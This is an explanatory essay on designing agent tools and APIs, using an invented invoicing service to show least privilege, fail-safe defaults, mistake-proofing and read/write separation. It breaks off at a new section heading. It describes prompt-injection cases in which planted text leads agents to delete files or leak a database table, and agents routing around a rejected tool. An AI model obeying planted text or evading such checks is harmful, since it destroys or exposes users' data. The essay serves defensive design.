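# Designing tools and APIs that limit the damage AI agents can do by mistake

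## How an agent's tool call becomes a real effect

An AI agent is a large language model, a system trained to produce text, connected by tools to software it can operate. A tool is a function that the model can call by name with arguments. The model learns how to use it from a text description of what it does and a schema, a machine-readable definition of the arguments it takes. Some tools only read information, for example by searching the web or looking up a record. Others change a database, send an email or pay a bill. A mistake by a model without tools produces a wrong answer, but the same mistake made through a tool that acts can delete someone's records.

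The tool provider makes and runs the service that does the work, and the agent builder combines a model, its instructions and a set of tools into an agent. The two often do not know each other. The provider usually cannot choose the model or see its instructions, but it can still do a good deal to limit the damage because it decides what its service will accept.

The question has become more pressing as agents have moved from reading to acting. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 public tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 into those that perceive, those that reason and those that act. Over these sixteen months, acting tools rose from 27% to 65% of usage, measured by downloads of software packages. Tools for operating a browser or a whole computer drove most of the rise. Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 tool packages to download counts, credited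 each download to every tool in the package, and did not observe any tool calls. Stein grants that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out. Only 36% of the published tools act. The direction of the trend looks sound, but the exact percentages deserve little weight. Payment tools are a smaller group, but the number of packages able to execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein also notes that agents have already deleted live databases by mistake, as happened to the firm PocketOS and a customer of the coding platform Replit.

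### The path of one call

All the tools in Stein's collection follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 to give AI applications a common way to connect to external tools. The host is the application, such as a chat window or coding assistant, that runs the model and forwards its tool calls. The server is the program that offers tools to the host. A service's provider may write the server itself, or an outside developer may write it as a thin layer over the provider's API (application programming interface, the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs).

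Take an invented example, an online invoicing service for small businesses. Its makers want agents to be able to use it, and in a hurry they publish three tools:

- `run_sql(query)` executes any statement in SQL, the standard database language, on the live database.
- `delete_customer(name)` removes the customer with that name.
- `send_invoices(filter)` emails every invoice that matches a filter.

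A bookkeeper opens a chat application connected to this service and types: "Get rid of the old Harbour Bakery account, they closed last year."

Before the model can call a tool, the host has to find out which tools exist. In the July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the host sends the server a `tools/list` request and gets back each tool's name, description and input schema. It places these definitions in the model's context, the text on which the model bases its next output. To the model, `delete_customer` is just a name, a sentence or two of description, and one string parameter.

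The model then writes a call, which is a structured request that other software carries out. The model "never runs anything on its own" (Anthropic, *How tool use works*), and OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same division of labour. Here the request contains the tool's name and one argument, `{"name": "Harbour Bakery"}`.

Next the host decides whether to forward the call. The specification recommends but does not require that applications ask the user to confirm operations. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) classified 1,723 host applications from GitHub and found that 37.2% hold a tool call until a person approves it. The rest forward calls to any enabled tool without waiting for approval.

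A tool call reaches the server as a short message containing the method `tools/call`, the tool's name and the arguments. Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) shows such a call as one self-contained web request that any copy of the server can handle, with no session linking it to earlier requests. The full conversation history deliberately stays with the host, and Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states that servers "should not be able to read the whole conversation". This is sensible for privacy, but it also affects safety, because the bookkeeper's remark that the bakery closed last year never reaches the invoicing service. The service can check the request only by its contents, the credential that came with it and the service's own records.

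The credential is typically a token, a string of characters that identifies an account and its permissions. The service looks up the token, finds that the account may delete customers, and runs the deletion. Until then, the agent's tool call is only text. A valid token shows which account is acting, but not whether the account's owner wanted to delete this particular customer.

The server returns the result as text, such as "Customer deleted", and the host adds it to the model's context. If the call fails, the server can return an error message in the same way, and the Model Context Protocol specification recommends passing that message to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. In either case, the model's information about what happened is only as good as the returned text, and "Customer deleted" doesn't identify which customer was deleted.

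### A caller that may not know what it wants

Providers designed most existing APIs for human developers and the scripts they write. A developer reads the documentation, chooses a call, tries it on sample data and fixes what breaks. The finished script then makes the same kind of call every night. An endpoint (a single operation of an API) that deletes a customer by name is tolerable here because the developer has checked that names are unique or added a lookup. Much of the safety came from this preparation, so providers did not have to build it into the API.

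In ordinary software, code determines which function runs and when, but in the applications that Majeed and colleagues examined, the model chooses the tool and when to call it. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* describes a tool as a contract between a deterministic system, which gives the same output for the same input, and an agent, which can respond differently each time from the same starting point. It lists tools that merely wrap existing endpoints as a common error. It mostly discusses agents that fail to finish their tasks, but the failures it names, which are calling the wrong tool, passing the wrong parameters, calling too few tools, and misprocessing a response, can also cause harm.

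For a provider, the ways in which an agent departs from the careful developer come down to six:

- It misreads the task. The bookkeeper asks for "the new invoices" to go out, and the model calls `send_invoices` with a filter for everything unpaid. The filter is valid, and it also matches four hundred invoices that customers received months ago.
- It picks the wrong target. The invented service has two customers called Harbour Bakery, one closed and one very much open, and `delete_customer` removes whichever the database returns first.
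- It gets an argument wrong. Asked to mark one September invoice as paid, the model sends `run_sql` an update whose condition names the customer and leaves out the invoice number. Every invoice that customer owes is now paid, on paper.
- It retries blindly. A call times out, the agent cannot tell whether the service acted before the connection dropped, and it sends the call again.
- It obeys instructions planted in content it has read. Models receive data and commands through the same channel, text, so a line in a customer's email can work as an order. Security researchers call this prompt injection.
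- It holds a credential broader than the task. An agent that only needs to send reminders carries an administrator's token, because that was the token at hand.

The last of these is a mistake a person makes at setup. It causes no harm until one of the others occurs, and then it determines how much damage is done.

Stricter formatting prevents only a small part of these mistakes. OpenAI offers a strict setting under which the arguments a model writes always fit the tool's schema, which prevents a date in a field meant for a number. But a text field's schema allows "Harbour Bakery" even if the user meant a different bakery, and it allows a disastrous SQL statement, because both are valid strings.

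### Informing, asking and enforcing

A limit is safe by construction when the service enforces it, whatever the model does. Suppose the invoicing service rejects any request to delete a customer with an invoice from the past twelve months. The check runs in the service's code before the database changes, so rewording the call can't get around it, and a mistaken request to delete the open Harbour Bakery fails.

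Two weaker measures can look much like this in a tool's documentation. The first informs the model or the host of the danger, either by writing "permanently deletes the customer" in the description or by attaching an annotation, a declared property that marks the tool as destructive. The specification treats annotations as optional descriptions and requires hosts to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server. The second asks the model to be careful, for instance by instructing it to check with the user before deleting or by adding a `confirm` argument that it must set to true. The model can set that argument without checking with the user.

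*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a user asked an agent to list some notes and delete one called "old draft". The returned list contained a planted instruction to delete "tax records 2025" as well. On a server whose delete tool had only an annotation marking it as destructive, five low-cost models attempted the unwanted deletion 180 times and succeeded every time. Another version of the server refused any deletion without `confirm=true`. The tool's schema and refusal message both named the flag, and even when the planted text left it out, the models supplied it themselves and completed 127 of 169 attempted deletions.

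It helps to split the risk in two:

P(damage) = P(the model attempts the call) × P(the call takes effect, given the attempt)

Informing and asking act almost entirely on the first factor, how often the model attempts the harmful call. They can help a lot, but the number of attempts varied widely by model. In the annotation-only runs, one model never attempted the deletion, while the other four ranged from 8 attempts in 80 runs to 80 in 80. Stronger models might well attempt it less often, but the provider of a public tool does not choose the model, and every attempt on the annotated tool took effect. Enforcement lowers the second factor, the chance that an attempt takes effect, and it works equally well for every model that connects.

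A rule that blocks a mistaken deletion also blocks the identical deletion when the user wants it, so somebody has to build another route for the legitimate case. The rule enforces only the limit that someone wrote down. The twelve-month rule, for example, doesn't protect a dormant customer whom the agent confuses with another dormant customer. A misread task is the hardest error for a service to catch, because the conversation stays with the host and the service can compare a call with its own records but not with the user's request.

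### Two principles from 1975

Much of this has had names in computer security for half a century. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder about computers shared by many people, lists eight design principles in its opening part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*. Two of them recur throughout the design of tools for agents.

Least privilege means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder say its main benefit is that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error", so they put honest mistakes ahead of attacks. An agent that sends reminders should therefore hold a credential that can only send reminders. Under MCP, a server may list only the tools that the caller's permissions cover, and a model is unlikely to call a tool it has no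 definition for. The principle is nearly impossible to apply at the tool level with the invented `run_sql`, because any caller can do whatever the tool's database login allows.

Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless a rule permits it, and the designer has to justify each exception. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because a flawed rule that grants permission tends to refuse somebody who should get in, and that person complains, while a flawed rule that forbids things tends to let something through, and nobody may notice. Suppose the invoicing company blocks `run_sql` statements that begin with DELETE or DROP. The list omits TRUNCATE, which also empties a table, and nothing reveals the omission until an agent uses it. The principle also applies when a check cannot run. A service that refuses when it cannot complete a check fails closed, and one that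 proceeds anyway fails open. If `send_invoices` receives a filter it cannot interpret, failing closed means sending nothing, and failing open means emailing every customer.

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper also excludes features "usable only for mistake prevention" from its definition of security, because they stop accidents but would not stop a determined user. A `confirm` flag is such a feature. It might be enough for a clumsy but well-meaning caller. But when an agent acts on a planted instruction, the action is a mistake from the user's point of view and an attacker designed it, so safeguards for agents have to withstand deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

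Another principle on the same list, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. An agent that finds no delete tool in the invoicing company's MCP server may still be able to delete an invoice with browser tools, the kind behind Stein's rising figures. It could open the company's website, where the bookkeeper is already logged in, and press the delete button. If the twelve-month rule exists only in the MCP server's code, it won't stop that deletion. The service itself has to enforce the rule, whether a request comes through the tool, the website or an older API.

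## Mistake-proofing and forcing functions from human-factors design

Designers of machines faced this problem decades before AI agents existed. Even well-trained operators of cars, infusion pumps and assembly lines sometimes make mistakes, and the designer is not there to help. Human-factors design, the study of how to fit equipment to the people who use it, developed terms for these errors and devices to guard against them. Most of the devices also work for agents, but some depend on a human operator.

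### Slips, mistakes and door handles

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (2013), in *The Design of Everyday Things*, divides errors into slips and mistakes, a classification he developed with the psychologist James Reason. In a slip, a person intends one action and performs another. Norman, for example, once poured milk into his coffee and then put the cup in the refrigerator. In a mistake, the goal or plan is wrong, though the person may carry it out perfectly. For example, the "Gimli Glider", a Boeing 767, made an emergency landing after somebody computed the weight of its fuel in pounds instead of kilograms.

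Two kinds of slip matter most for tools. In a description-similarity slip, a person does the right thing to the wrong object because the two objects look alike, as in deleting the open Harbour Bakery instead of the closed one. In a mode error, a control does different things in different states of the device, and the operator is wrong about the current state. Norman traces many slips to skilled people acting automatically, which is why experts slip more than novices. That explanation may not fit a language model at all, but tool providers can still use the distinction between slips and mistakes, because it separates errors in carrying out a plan from errors in the plan itself.

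Where a check runs determines what it can catch. If the agent has the right plan but names the wrong customer in its request, the service may detect that the account is still active. If the bookkeeper asked to "get rid of" a bakery, meaning only to take it off a mailing list, and the agent misunderstood, every later step follows the wrong plan and looks correct. *What Is Mistake-Proofing?*, the opening chapter of a handbook from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, explains that designers can block a departure from the correct intention only if they know that intention before the action. Mistake-proofing therefore works better on slips in carrying out a plan than on mistakes in the plan itself, especially for a service that has no access to the conversation.

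Confirmation dialogs show the same split. Norman describes pressing Command and W when he meant to type a capital W. The dialog asking whether to close the window surprises him, so he cancels. When he means to close a window but has the wrong one active, he expects the dialog and accepts it without reading it. A model working from a wrong plan is in much the same position when a tool asks it to set `confirm` to true. A later section covers approval from a person separately.

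Norman also distinguishes affordances, the actions possible with an object, from signifiers, the cues that show which action to take and where. A flat plate on a door provides both, since a hand can only push it and anyone can see that. Norman considers a simple door that needs a "push" sign a design failure.

A tool's affordances are the requests its service will accept. Its signifiers are its name, its description and the text in its schema. If the invoicing company describes `run_sql` as "Look up customer data", this suggests that the tool reads data, but it can also delete it. An annotation is also a signifier, so a wrong one doesn't change what the tool can do.

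### Devices that block the next step

A forcing function is a constraint under which failure at one stage prevents the next stage from happening. Norman takes three types from safety engineering:

- An interlock forces operations into the proper order. A microwave oven cuts its power the instant someone opens the door.
- A lock-in keeps an operation going, or keeps someone in a space, until it is safe to stop. A playpen is the literal case, and a program that won't close before the user deals with unsaved work is the familiar one.
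- A lockout keeps people away from danger. In many American public buildings a gate on the stairs at ground level stops people who are fleeing a fire from running on down into the basement.

The invoicing company's rule against deleting customers with recent invoices is a lockout. An interlock would block emailing an invoice that nobody had approved, and a lock-in would keep the month's accounts open until every payment had an invoice attached.

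Forcing functions get in the way, so people defeat them. Some trains and power tools stop unless the operator holds down a "dead man's switch". Operators tied or weighted the switch down, so designers built versions that require medium pressure, repeated presses or answers to questions.

Manufacturing developed similar devices separately. Shigeo Shingo, one of the engineers behind Toyota's production system, called them poka-yoke, Japanese for avoiding errors. Grout and Downs's *A Brief Tutorial on Mistake-proofing, Poka-Yoke, and ZQC* quotes his reasoning that workers' errors cause defects, but an error does not become a defect if somebody notices and corrects it in time.

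Shingo sorted the devices by what they do about an error. A control device stops the process. A warning device signals and lets the process continue, and Shingo accepted it only where the effects were slight or a control was too costly or too difficult to build. He also sorted them by how they notice the error:

- Contact methods check shape or some other physical property. A 3.5-inch diskette has one angled corner, and the drive accepts it in only one orientation.
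- Fixed-value methods count. A worker who must put two springs into a switch first counts two into a dish, and a spring left in the dish at the end reveals the omission.
- Motion-step methods check the order of steps. A car that stays in Park until the driver presses the brake does this.

The dish only warns, because nothing stops the worker from passing the switch along. Grout and Downs also describe a device at General Motors that controls the process. A machine welded nuts to sheet metal out of the operator's sight, and it used to run through its cycle even when no nut had arrived. Engineers ran an insulated wire through the electrode so that current flowed only if a nut was touching it, and the machine now stays idle without one.

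### Evidence from hospitals and factories

Hospital tubing is the closest parallel to a tool that accepts inputs it should reject. For a long time, the tubes that carry drugs into veins, the stomach, the airways and the space around the spinal cord all used the same fitting, the Luer connector. *Accidental epidural catheter removal rates and strength required for disconnection* attributes cases of drugs given by the wrong route to this standardization. The International Organization for Standardization began replacing the universal fitting in 2010, and in 2016 it issued a standard for spinal and epidural connectors that do not fit intravenous lines.

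The shape of a fitting can prevent errors that instruction cannot. In the case described in *Inadvertent Epidural and Intravenous Line Swap*, the patient interfered with the lines on an ordinary ward at a quiet time. The report suggests better patient education but concedes that this patient would not have understood it, and it also recommends fittings that nobody could misconnect.

The new spinal connectors keep out intravenous syringes, but they still accept a spinal syringe filled from the wrong vial. *Refractory Status Epilepticus Following Erroneous Intrathecal Injection of Tranexamic Acid* describes a case in which a clinician injected a drug against bleeding into the spinal fluid. The redesign also introduced new faults, as clinicians later reported blocked connectors and connectors that separated from their filters.

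The case for design over training rests more on reasoning about how design prevents errors than on measurements of its effect. Laba, Mariyaselvam and colleagues (2014), in *Introducing an arterial non-injectable connector into clinical practice*, studied a fitting that lets staff draw blood from an artery but not inject into it. They had fifteen junior doctors treat a simulated patient who had a slow heartbeat, two lines into veins and one into an artery, and assessed the chance of an injection into the artery. The simulation was purely descriptive. The controlled part, a laboratory trial, compared the spread of bacteria through the new fitting and the standard one. Neither part compared the fitting with training or a warning label.

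Shingo's best-known figure has a similar weakness. According to the trade publication Six Sigma Daily, he reported zero monthly defects in 1977 on a line that assembled 30,000 washing machines a month. The figure is his own and has no comparison line. Even if one machine in ten thousand were defective, about one month in twenty would pass without a defect, so a single clean month would be limited evidence. Likewise, a short test that finds no errors could miss an error rate that matters across millions of agent calls.

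Safety agencies still rank design changes first. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Mistake Proofing Intervention Effectiveness Hierarchy* lists interlocks and forcing functions among the stronger actions, checklists among the intermediate ones and double checks among the weaker. The ranking is a reasonable summary of professional judgement, but it does not estimate how many errors each action would prevent.

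### What carries over to a language model

Constraints that make a wrong call impossible to express work as well for AI agents as for people, because they depend only on the request. A spinal connector prevents a wrong connection whether a nurse or a confused patient attempts it. Suppose the invoicing company gives every customer an identifier starting with `cus_` and every invoice one starting with `inv_`. If a model puts an invoice's identifier in the customer field, the API rejects the call. But if it sends the identifier of the wrong Harbour Bakery, the call goes through, just as the right syringe can be filled from the wrong vial. A later section explains how typed arguments can reduce this risk.

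The best-known example from agent building concerns file paths. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Schluntz and Zhang, December 2024) advises readers to "poka-yoke your tools". The Anthropic team had built an agent for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. The agent's tools accepted relative file paths, which start from the current directory, and the model made errors with these paths after the agent had moved out of the project's root directory. The team changed the tools to require absolute paths, which start from the top of the file system, and reports that the model then used the tools "flawlessly".

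In Norman's terms, the relative path invited a mode error because the current directory was a hidden state that changed what the argument meant. Requiring an absolute path removed the mode. In Shingo's terms, the requirement is a control device that uses a contact method, because the tool checks the argument's form and accepts only absolute paths. The evidence is the builders' own report on a 2024 model, which gives no error counts from before and after the change, and an absolute path can still name the wrong file. The mechanism is therefore more credible than the claim that it worked "flawlessly".

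The same team used a fixed-value method for edits. As Anthropic described it in January 2025, the model supplies the old text and the new text, and the tool makes the replacement only if the old text occurs exactly once in the file. Otherwise it returns an error and the model can try again. A similar check in `delete_customer` would refuse to delete "Harbour Bakery" if two customers had that name. `send_invoices` could require the caller to state how many invoices it expects to send, and refuse if the filter matches a different number, such as 412 instead of 12. This catches a filter that is broader than the model intended. But if the model takes "the new invoices" to mean all unpaid invoices, it will count 412 itself and the check will pass.

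Cues that rely on perception or discomfort are less likely to work on AI models. Aircraft designers shape the flap lever like a flap so that pilots can recognize it by touch. Norman also recommends making irreversible actions harder to perform. Even a little extra effort helps people, because it gives them time to think and perhaps makes them worry about embarrassing themselves in front of a colleague. For a model, three extra calls only mean more text to produce, and it is uncertain whether they make it reconsider. Moving a dangerous control to the far end of the panel has no real equivalent, since the host places all the tool definitions in the same context. Leaving the dangerous tool off the list does work, and it goes further than Norman's advice to keep irrelevant controls off the screen.

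Labels work better on models than on people. Norman describes operators who tape over warning lights and silence alarms, whereas a model receives the full description of every tool the host loads, every time. A well-written tool description is therefore worth more than a sign on a door. But a false description can mislead a model, because it arrives through the same channel as a true one.

A blocked model may also look for another way through. People do this too. When a glass cabinet in Norman's home opened only when pushed, users pried at it with fingernails and knife blades. Anthropic called its 2024 model "tenacious" and observed that, given enough time, it could often find its way around a problem. That trait is mostly useful in a coding agent, but in the invoicing service, an agent whose `delete_customer` call has just been rejected may try `run_sql` instead.

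A forcing function for agents must therefore meet two conditions that a microwave door easily meets. The agent must have no way around it and must not be able to satisfy it alone. If the service requires a call to `approve_invoice` before `send_invoice` and the agent has access to both tools, it can make both calls itself, just as an operator can hold down a pedal with a weight.

### An order of preference

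*What Is Mistake-Proofing?* prefers preventing an error to detecting one. Within each approach it prefers devices that force the correct action, then devices that shut the process down, then warnings, then sensory alerts such as a sound. The strongest devices need the least attention and leave the user the least discretion. The handbook treats reducing an error's effects as a further approach, through easy correction or through "decoupling", which separates the error from the moment when it becomes irreversible. A computer's trash folder does this. Put together, and applied to the invented service, these preferences give an order:

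1. Make the error impossible. The service offers agents no call that can delete a customer with recent invoices.
2. Detect the error and stop. A name that matches two customers produces a refusal.
3. Make the error recoverable. A deleted customer stays restorable for thirty days.
4. Warn. The tool's description states that deletion removes the customer's history.

Warnings rank last among mistake-proofing methods because the process continues even if no one heeds them, as it did on the annotation-only server that Yao and colleagues tested.

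Recovery's place in the order is more debatable. *What Is Mistake-Proofing?* rates effortless correction as often nearly as good as making no error, and Norman calls undo perhaps the most powerful tool for reducing an error's impact. Detection catches only the errors someone thought to check for, while a thirty-day restore also covers a misread request that no check could recognise, provided somebody notices in time. A provider that can easily make deletion reversible might well do that before adding more validation rules. The order still holds for `send_invoices`, because nobody can recall four hundred emails once they are sent.

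Combining these measures helps only if they fail for different reasons. James Reason compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up, and Norman concludes that the safeguards should use very different mechanisms. If two safeguards each miss one error in ten and their failures are independent, together they miss one in a hundred. A single planted instruction can get past both a warning in the tool's description and a `confirm` flag because both depend on the same model's judgement, whereas a restore window on the server does not.

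## Separating tools that read from tools that change things

The invoicing company's `run_sql` tool can look up a phone number or empty the customer table. If the host requires the bookkeeper to approve every call, it will interrupt her for dozens of harmless lookups, but if it lets the tool run without approval, deletions will run too. The usual remedy is to split the tool into one that can only read and another that makes changes.

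### An old rule from programming and the web

Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, made this separation a general rule in his 1988 book *Object-Oriented Software Construction*. Under command-query separation, a function either returns information about the data or changes the data, but never both. The `pop` operation that many languages offer for stacks breaks this rule because it removes the top item and returns it. Meyer preferred one operation that reads the top item and another that removes it, so a programmer can read the item repeatedly and get the same answer each time.

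HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to request web pages, has a similar rule. Its standard defines a request method as "safe" if a client using it is not asking the server to change anything. GET, which fetches a page, is safe, while POST and DELETE are not. Search engine crawlers rely on this when they follow millions of links without asking anyone.

The rule works only if site owners follow it. In 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, a browser add-on that fetched linked pages in advance to save time, as the standard allowed. Some web applications had put their delete commands behind ordinary links, and when the add-on followed those links, users lost data.

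Both rules allow minor side effects. A web server may log a GET request, even though logging changes a file, because the client didn't ask for that change. Meyer let a query store a copy of its answer for speed, as long as this didn't change the answer to any later query.

### What the split buys

Hosts commonly grant or withhold approval tool by tool. If reading and writing are separate tools, the host can let reads run unattended and stop only for writes. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives a rough measure of how often a host would then stop. The paper uses recorded runs of agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, from two public benchmarks, and counts the calls at which various approval rules would have paused. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the agents made 8,761 calls, and a rule based on the split between reads and writes would have paused at 1,895 of them,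 about 22%.

The split removes nearly four in five of the interruptions a user would face if the host asked every time. But of the 770 runs that originally succeeded, only 118 would have finished without a pause. Most of the benchmark tasks involve changing something, so a person would still have had to be there.

The split also lets a provider apply least privilege by issuing a credential that cannot write, which matters most when an agent runs unattended. Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, publishes a manual for its MCP server. Snap's *Supabase MCP Server*, a copy of that manual on another company's cloud service, advises approving only the read-only tools that an unattended monitoring routine needs and limiting them to one project. If the routine finds that something needs changing, it should stop and report a recommendation.

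### Where to enforce it

A provider can separate reading from writing in several places, some much stronger than others. The weakest is the tool's name, which, like its description, has no effect on which requests the service accepts.

A declared flag, such as MCP's `readOnlyHint` (covered in a later section), is a little better because the host can act on it. Waghmare and Sufi compared such flags with their own draft labels for the same tools. Of 292 tools flagged as read-only, they had labelled 12 as having some effect, and 10 of those as irreversible, a class that includes disclosing data to outsiders. They drafted the labels with AI assistance, and one of them reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions. The 4% disagreement is therefore a reason to doubt the flags, but not a reliable error rate.

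A stronger option is for the server to accept only queries that begin with SELECT, the SQL command for reading rows. But an opening SELECT is weak evidence that a query only reads, because a SELECT statement can call functions stored in the database, and those functions can write. Suppose a programmer at the invoicing company wrote a function called `close_account`. The query `SELECT close_account(17)` would pass the check and close the account. Waghmare and Sufi also say that an opening SELECT isn't enough to show that a query only reads.

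A check that parses the whole statement catches more, but it would still need information about what every function does, including functions added later. Supabase uses text inspection only as an extra warning. If its server and the host support confirmation requests, the server asks the user to confirm SQL that it recognises as destructive, and the manual warns that this "may not catch every destructive operation".

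#### Leaving the write tools out

A server can also have a mode that offers no write tools. GitHub (2026) provides one for its MCP server, which lets agents work with code repositories. The mode takes priority over every other setting, so a user who switches it on and also requests a write tool by name doesn't get the tool.

An engineer at the Japanese firm Classmethod tested the mode in July 2026 (*Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode*, 2026). The list of tools did not include `create_repository`, and when the engineer called it anyway, the server returned an unknown-tool error. The engineer found in the source code that the server leaves out any tool without the `readOnlyHint` flag. Forgetting the flag therefore only makes a tool unavailable, but wrongly setting it on a write tool leaves that tool available in read-only mode.

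Here the server itself acts on a flag that is normally only information for the host, so the flag becomes a limit. The limit covers only calls that pass through this server. If the user's token allows writing, an agent that can run GitHub's command-line program with the same token can still create the repository. The Classmethod engineer therefore suggests combining the mode with a narrowly scoped token.

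#### Roles and token scopes

The strongest place to enforce this separation is the credential, which the service or database checks on every request. Supabase restricts the credential and also leaves out tools. When a user adds `read_only=true` to the server's address, the server disables tools such as `apply_migration` and `delete_branch` and runs SQL as a database user without write permission. The database checks that permission when a statement tries to change a row, so the check doesn't depend on the statement's text. `SELECT close_account(17)` normally fails because the function tries to update a table that this user can only read.

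A read-only role in PostgreSQL may still be able to change data by calling a function, because a function's author can make it run with the owner's rights instead of the caller's. A provider that relies on a read-only role must therefore also control which functions the role may call.

Neon (2026), another PostgreSQL host, offers a mode that runs queries in read-only transactions, in which the database refuses changes to ordinary tables no matter who owns the function a query calls. SQL can end a transaction or start a new one, so the server must prevent a query's text from doing either. A read-only role and a read-only transaction fail for different reasons, so it's worth using both. Neither reliably stops a function that contacts another system.

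Token scopes can separate reading from writing across a whole service. *CockroachDB's Managed MCP Server* (Cockroach Labs, 2026) describes separate permissions for reading and writing the database, `mcp:read` and `mcp:write`. The server checks permissions before every tool runs. Even when a user has allowed writing, it offers no tool for DROP or TRUNCATE, which remove or empty whole tables.

According to Supabase's *Changelog* (2026), everyone has been able to create scoped tokens since 6 October 2026. The user chooses read-only or read-and-write access for each kind of resource. Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens* also states that users can still create tokens with full access, which reach even projects created later, and that a program connecting with the database password bypasses the token's permissions.

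Separating read tools from write tools doesn't limit what a credential allows if the same permission covers both. GitHub has separate tools for listing automated workflows and for triggering them, but its documentation gives `repo` as the required scope for each. A user whose token relies on these scopes can't choose ones that allow listing but not triggering. GitHub's newer fine-grained tokens allow narrower choices.

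### Which setting providers choose as the default

GitHub leaves read-only mode off unless the user asks for it. A post on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog, written about a year after MCP gained annotations in March 2025, reported that about 17% of users turn it on. We can't tell from this figure how many of the others need to write and how many never looked at the setting.

Supabase recommends read-only mode "by default", but a connection can write unless the user adds the setting. In July 2025 the developer Simon Willison quoted a passage from Supabase's manual in which the sample configuration was read-only, though he still wanted stronger warnings (Willison, 2025). The sample address in Snap's later copy of the manual lacks the read-only setting. Neo4j, which makes a graph database, also leaves read-only mode off by default. Neon's authorization screen grants write permission unless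 users deselect it.

Other providers restrict access by default. Cockroach Labs allows only reading until the user consents to writes. Customer.io, a marketing platform, announced in *New security and privacy settings for MCP connections* (2026) that editing live data and reading sensitive customer attributes now have separate switches, both off by default. In August 2026, Zep, which stores memories for agents, instead began letting new connections write by default, as described in *Memory MCP connections allow writes by default*. An administrator can make each connection read-only or turn off writes for the whole account.

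Zep's choice makes sense for a memory service, which isn't much use if an agent can't add to it, and Supabase built its server mainly for developers who want an agent to create tables. For a service that holds invoices or medical records, read-only is the better default because a user it wrongly blocks will notice and change the setting, as with any fail-safe default.

Some organisations can avoid the question by giving the agent the same permissions as the person using it. *Enterprise-managed auth for the Supabase MCP server* (Kilic and gregnr, 2026) describes an arrangement in which every employee who uses Supabase through Claude acts with the role they already have. An employee with a read-only role gets a read-only agent, but a database administrator's agent has all of the administrator's permissions.

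### When a read isn't harmless

Some reads have side effects that matter. Waghmare and Sufi's review included `browser_find`, a tool for searching within a web page. The AI assistant that proposed ratings suggested that the tool had no effect, but it missed an option that saves the output to a file. Saving to the wrong place could overwrite another file. The provider can remove the option or move it to a separate write tool.

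Reading can also have side effects because of the service's own logic. Suppose the invoicing service marks an invoice as "viewed" when anyone opens its link, and stops sending reminders for viewed invoices. An agent that opens forty links to check the amounts will stop the reminders for all forty invoices. Unlike a log entry, this changes what the service does next, so the tool isn't read-only in any useful sense. The company should give agents a way to fetch the amounts without changing the status.

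Reads can also expose private data. Supabase gives the example of a support ticket that contains planted instructions to copy a sensitive table into the reply. A developer asks an agent to look at the ticket, and the agent follows the planted instructions. In read-only mode the agent can't write the reply, so the data can't leak that way. Willison warns that the risk is still enormous. He uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. A read-only database connection still provides the first two, and another tool in the same session may provide the third.

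That other tool may itself look like a read. An agent that fetches a web page sends the page's address to an outside server, and the address can contain stolen data. In their replay, Waghmare and Sufi could trace 29 successful attacks to a particular action. The rule based on reads and writes would have paused at 18 of these actions. A rule that also paused when an agent used the web after reading data covered all 29, with only nine more pauses in the runs without attacks. The sample is small, and all eleven extra cases depend on treating web visits as a possible leak. Still, the replay shows why letting reads run unattended is reasonable when the aim is to prevent damage to records, but protects secrets poorly.

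A provider can narrow what the reads return. Customer.io's switch for sensitive attributes does this, and Cockroach Labs blocks its system tables.

Separating tools also makes the tool list longer, which takes up more of the model's context and gives the model more chances to choose the wrong tool. GitHub (2025) noted that a user who wanted only two tools, one for files and one for pull requests, had to load 27, and it began letting users select individual tools.

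In January 2026 GitHub also merged its project-management tools into three, `projects_list`, `projects_get` and `projects_write`. It reported saving around 23,000 tokens (the units in which models process text), half of what the tool list had used. GitHub merged reads only with reads and writes only with writes, so the two stayed separate. It didn't measure whether models chose tools better, but the example shows that separating reads from writes doesn't have to double the tool list.

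### Reworking `run_sql`

The invoicing company can replace `run_sql` with four reading tools: `find_customers(name)`, `get_customer(customer_id)`, `list_invoices(customer_id, status)` and `run_report(query)`. `run_report` still accepts SQL, for questions that nobody foresaw. The next section discusses whether to keep such a free-form tool.

All four connect to the database as a new role, `agent_reader`. The company first creates a set of views, which are stored queries that behave like tables, and leaves customers' bank details out of them. It then grants the role access to these views and nothing else:

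```sql
CREATE ROLE agent_reader LOGIN;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA agent_views TO agent_reader;
GRANT SELECT ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA agent_views TO agent_reader;
```

PostgreSQL refuses access to a table unless someone has granted it, but it normally lets every role call a new function. The company therefore also withdraws this role's access to functions that write, such as `close_account`. The server runs each report as a single statement in a read-only transaction and limits how long it can run and how many rows it can return.

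Separate tools, such as `mark_invoice_paid(invoice_id)`, make changes. They use a different database role and require a token with write permission. New connections start without that permission, so the server leaves the write tools off their list. The service also rejects any write request made with a read-only token, even if it arrives by another route.

The agent in the earlier example marked all of a customer's invoices as paid because it left out the invoice number. If it sends the same update through `run_report`, the database returns a permission error and no invoice changes. The bookkeeper can still ask which Harbour Bakery closed last year, and `find_customers` returns both customers with that name, each with its identifier and status. If she then allows the agent to write, it could still pass the wrong identifier to `delete_customer`. Preventing that mistake depends on how the write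 tools are designed.

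## Narrow typed actions compared with shells, SQL and code execution

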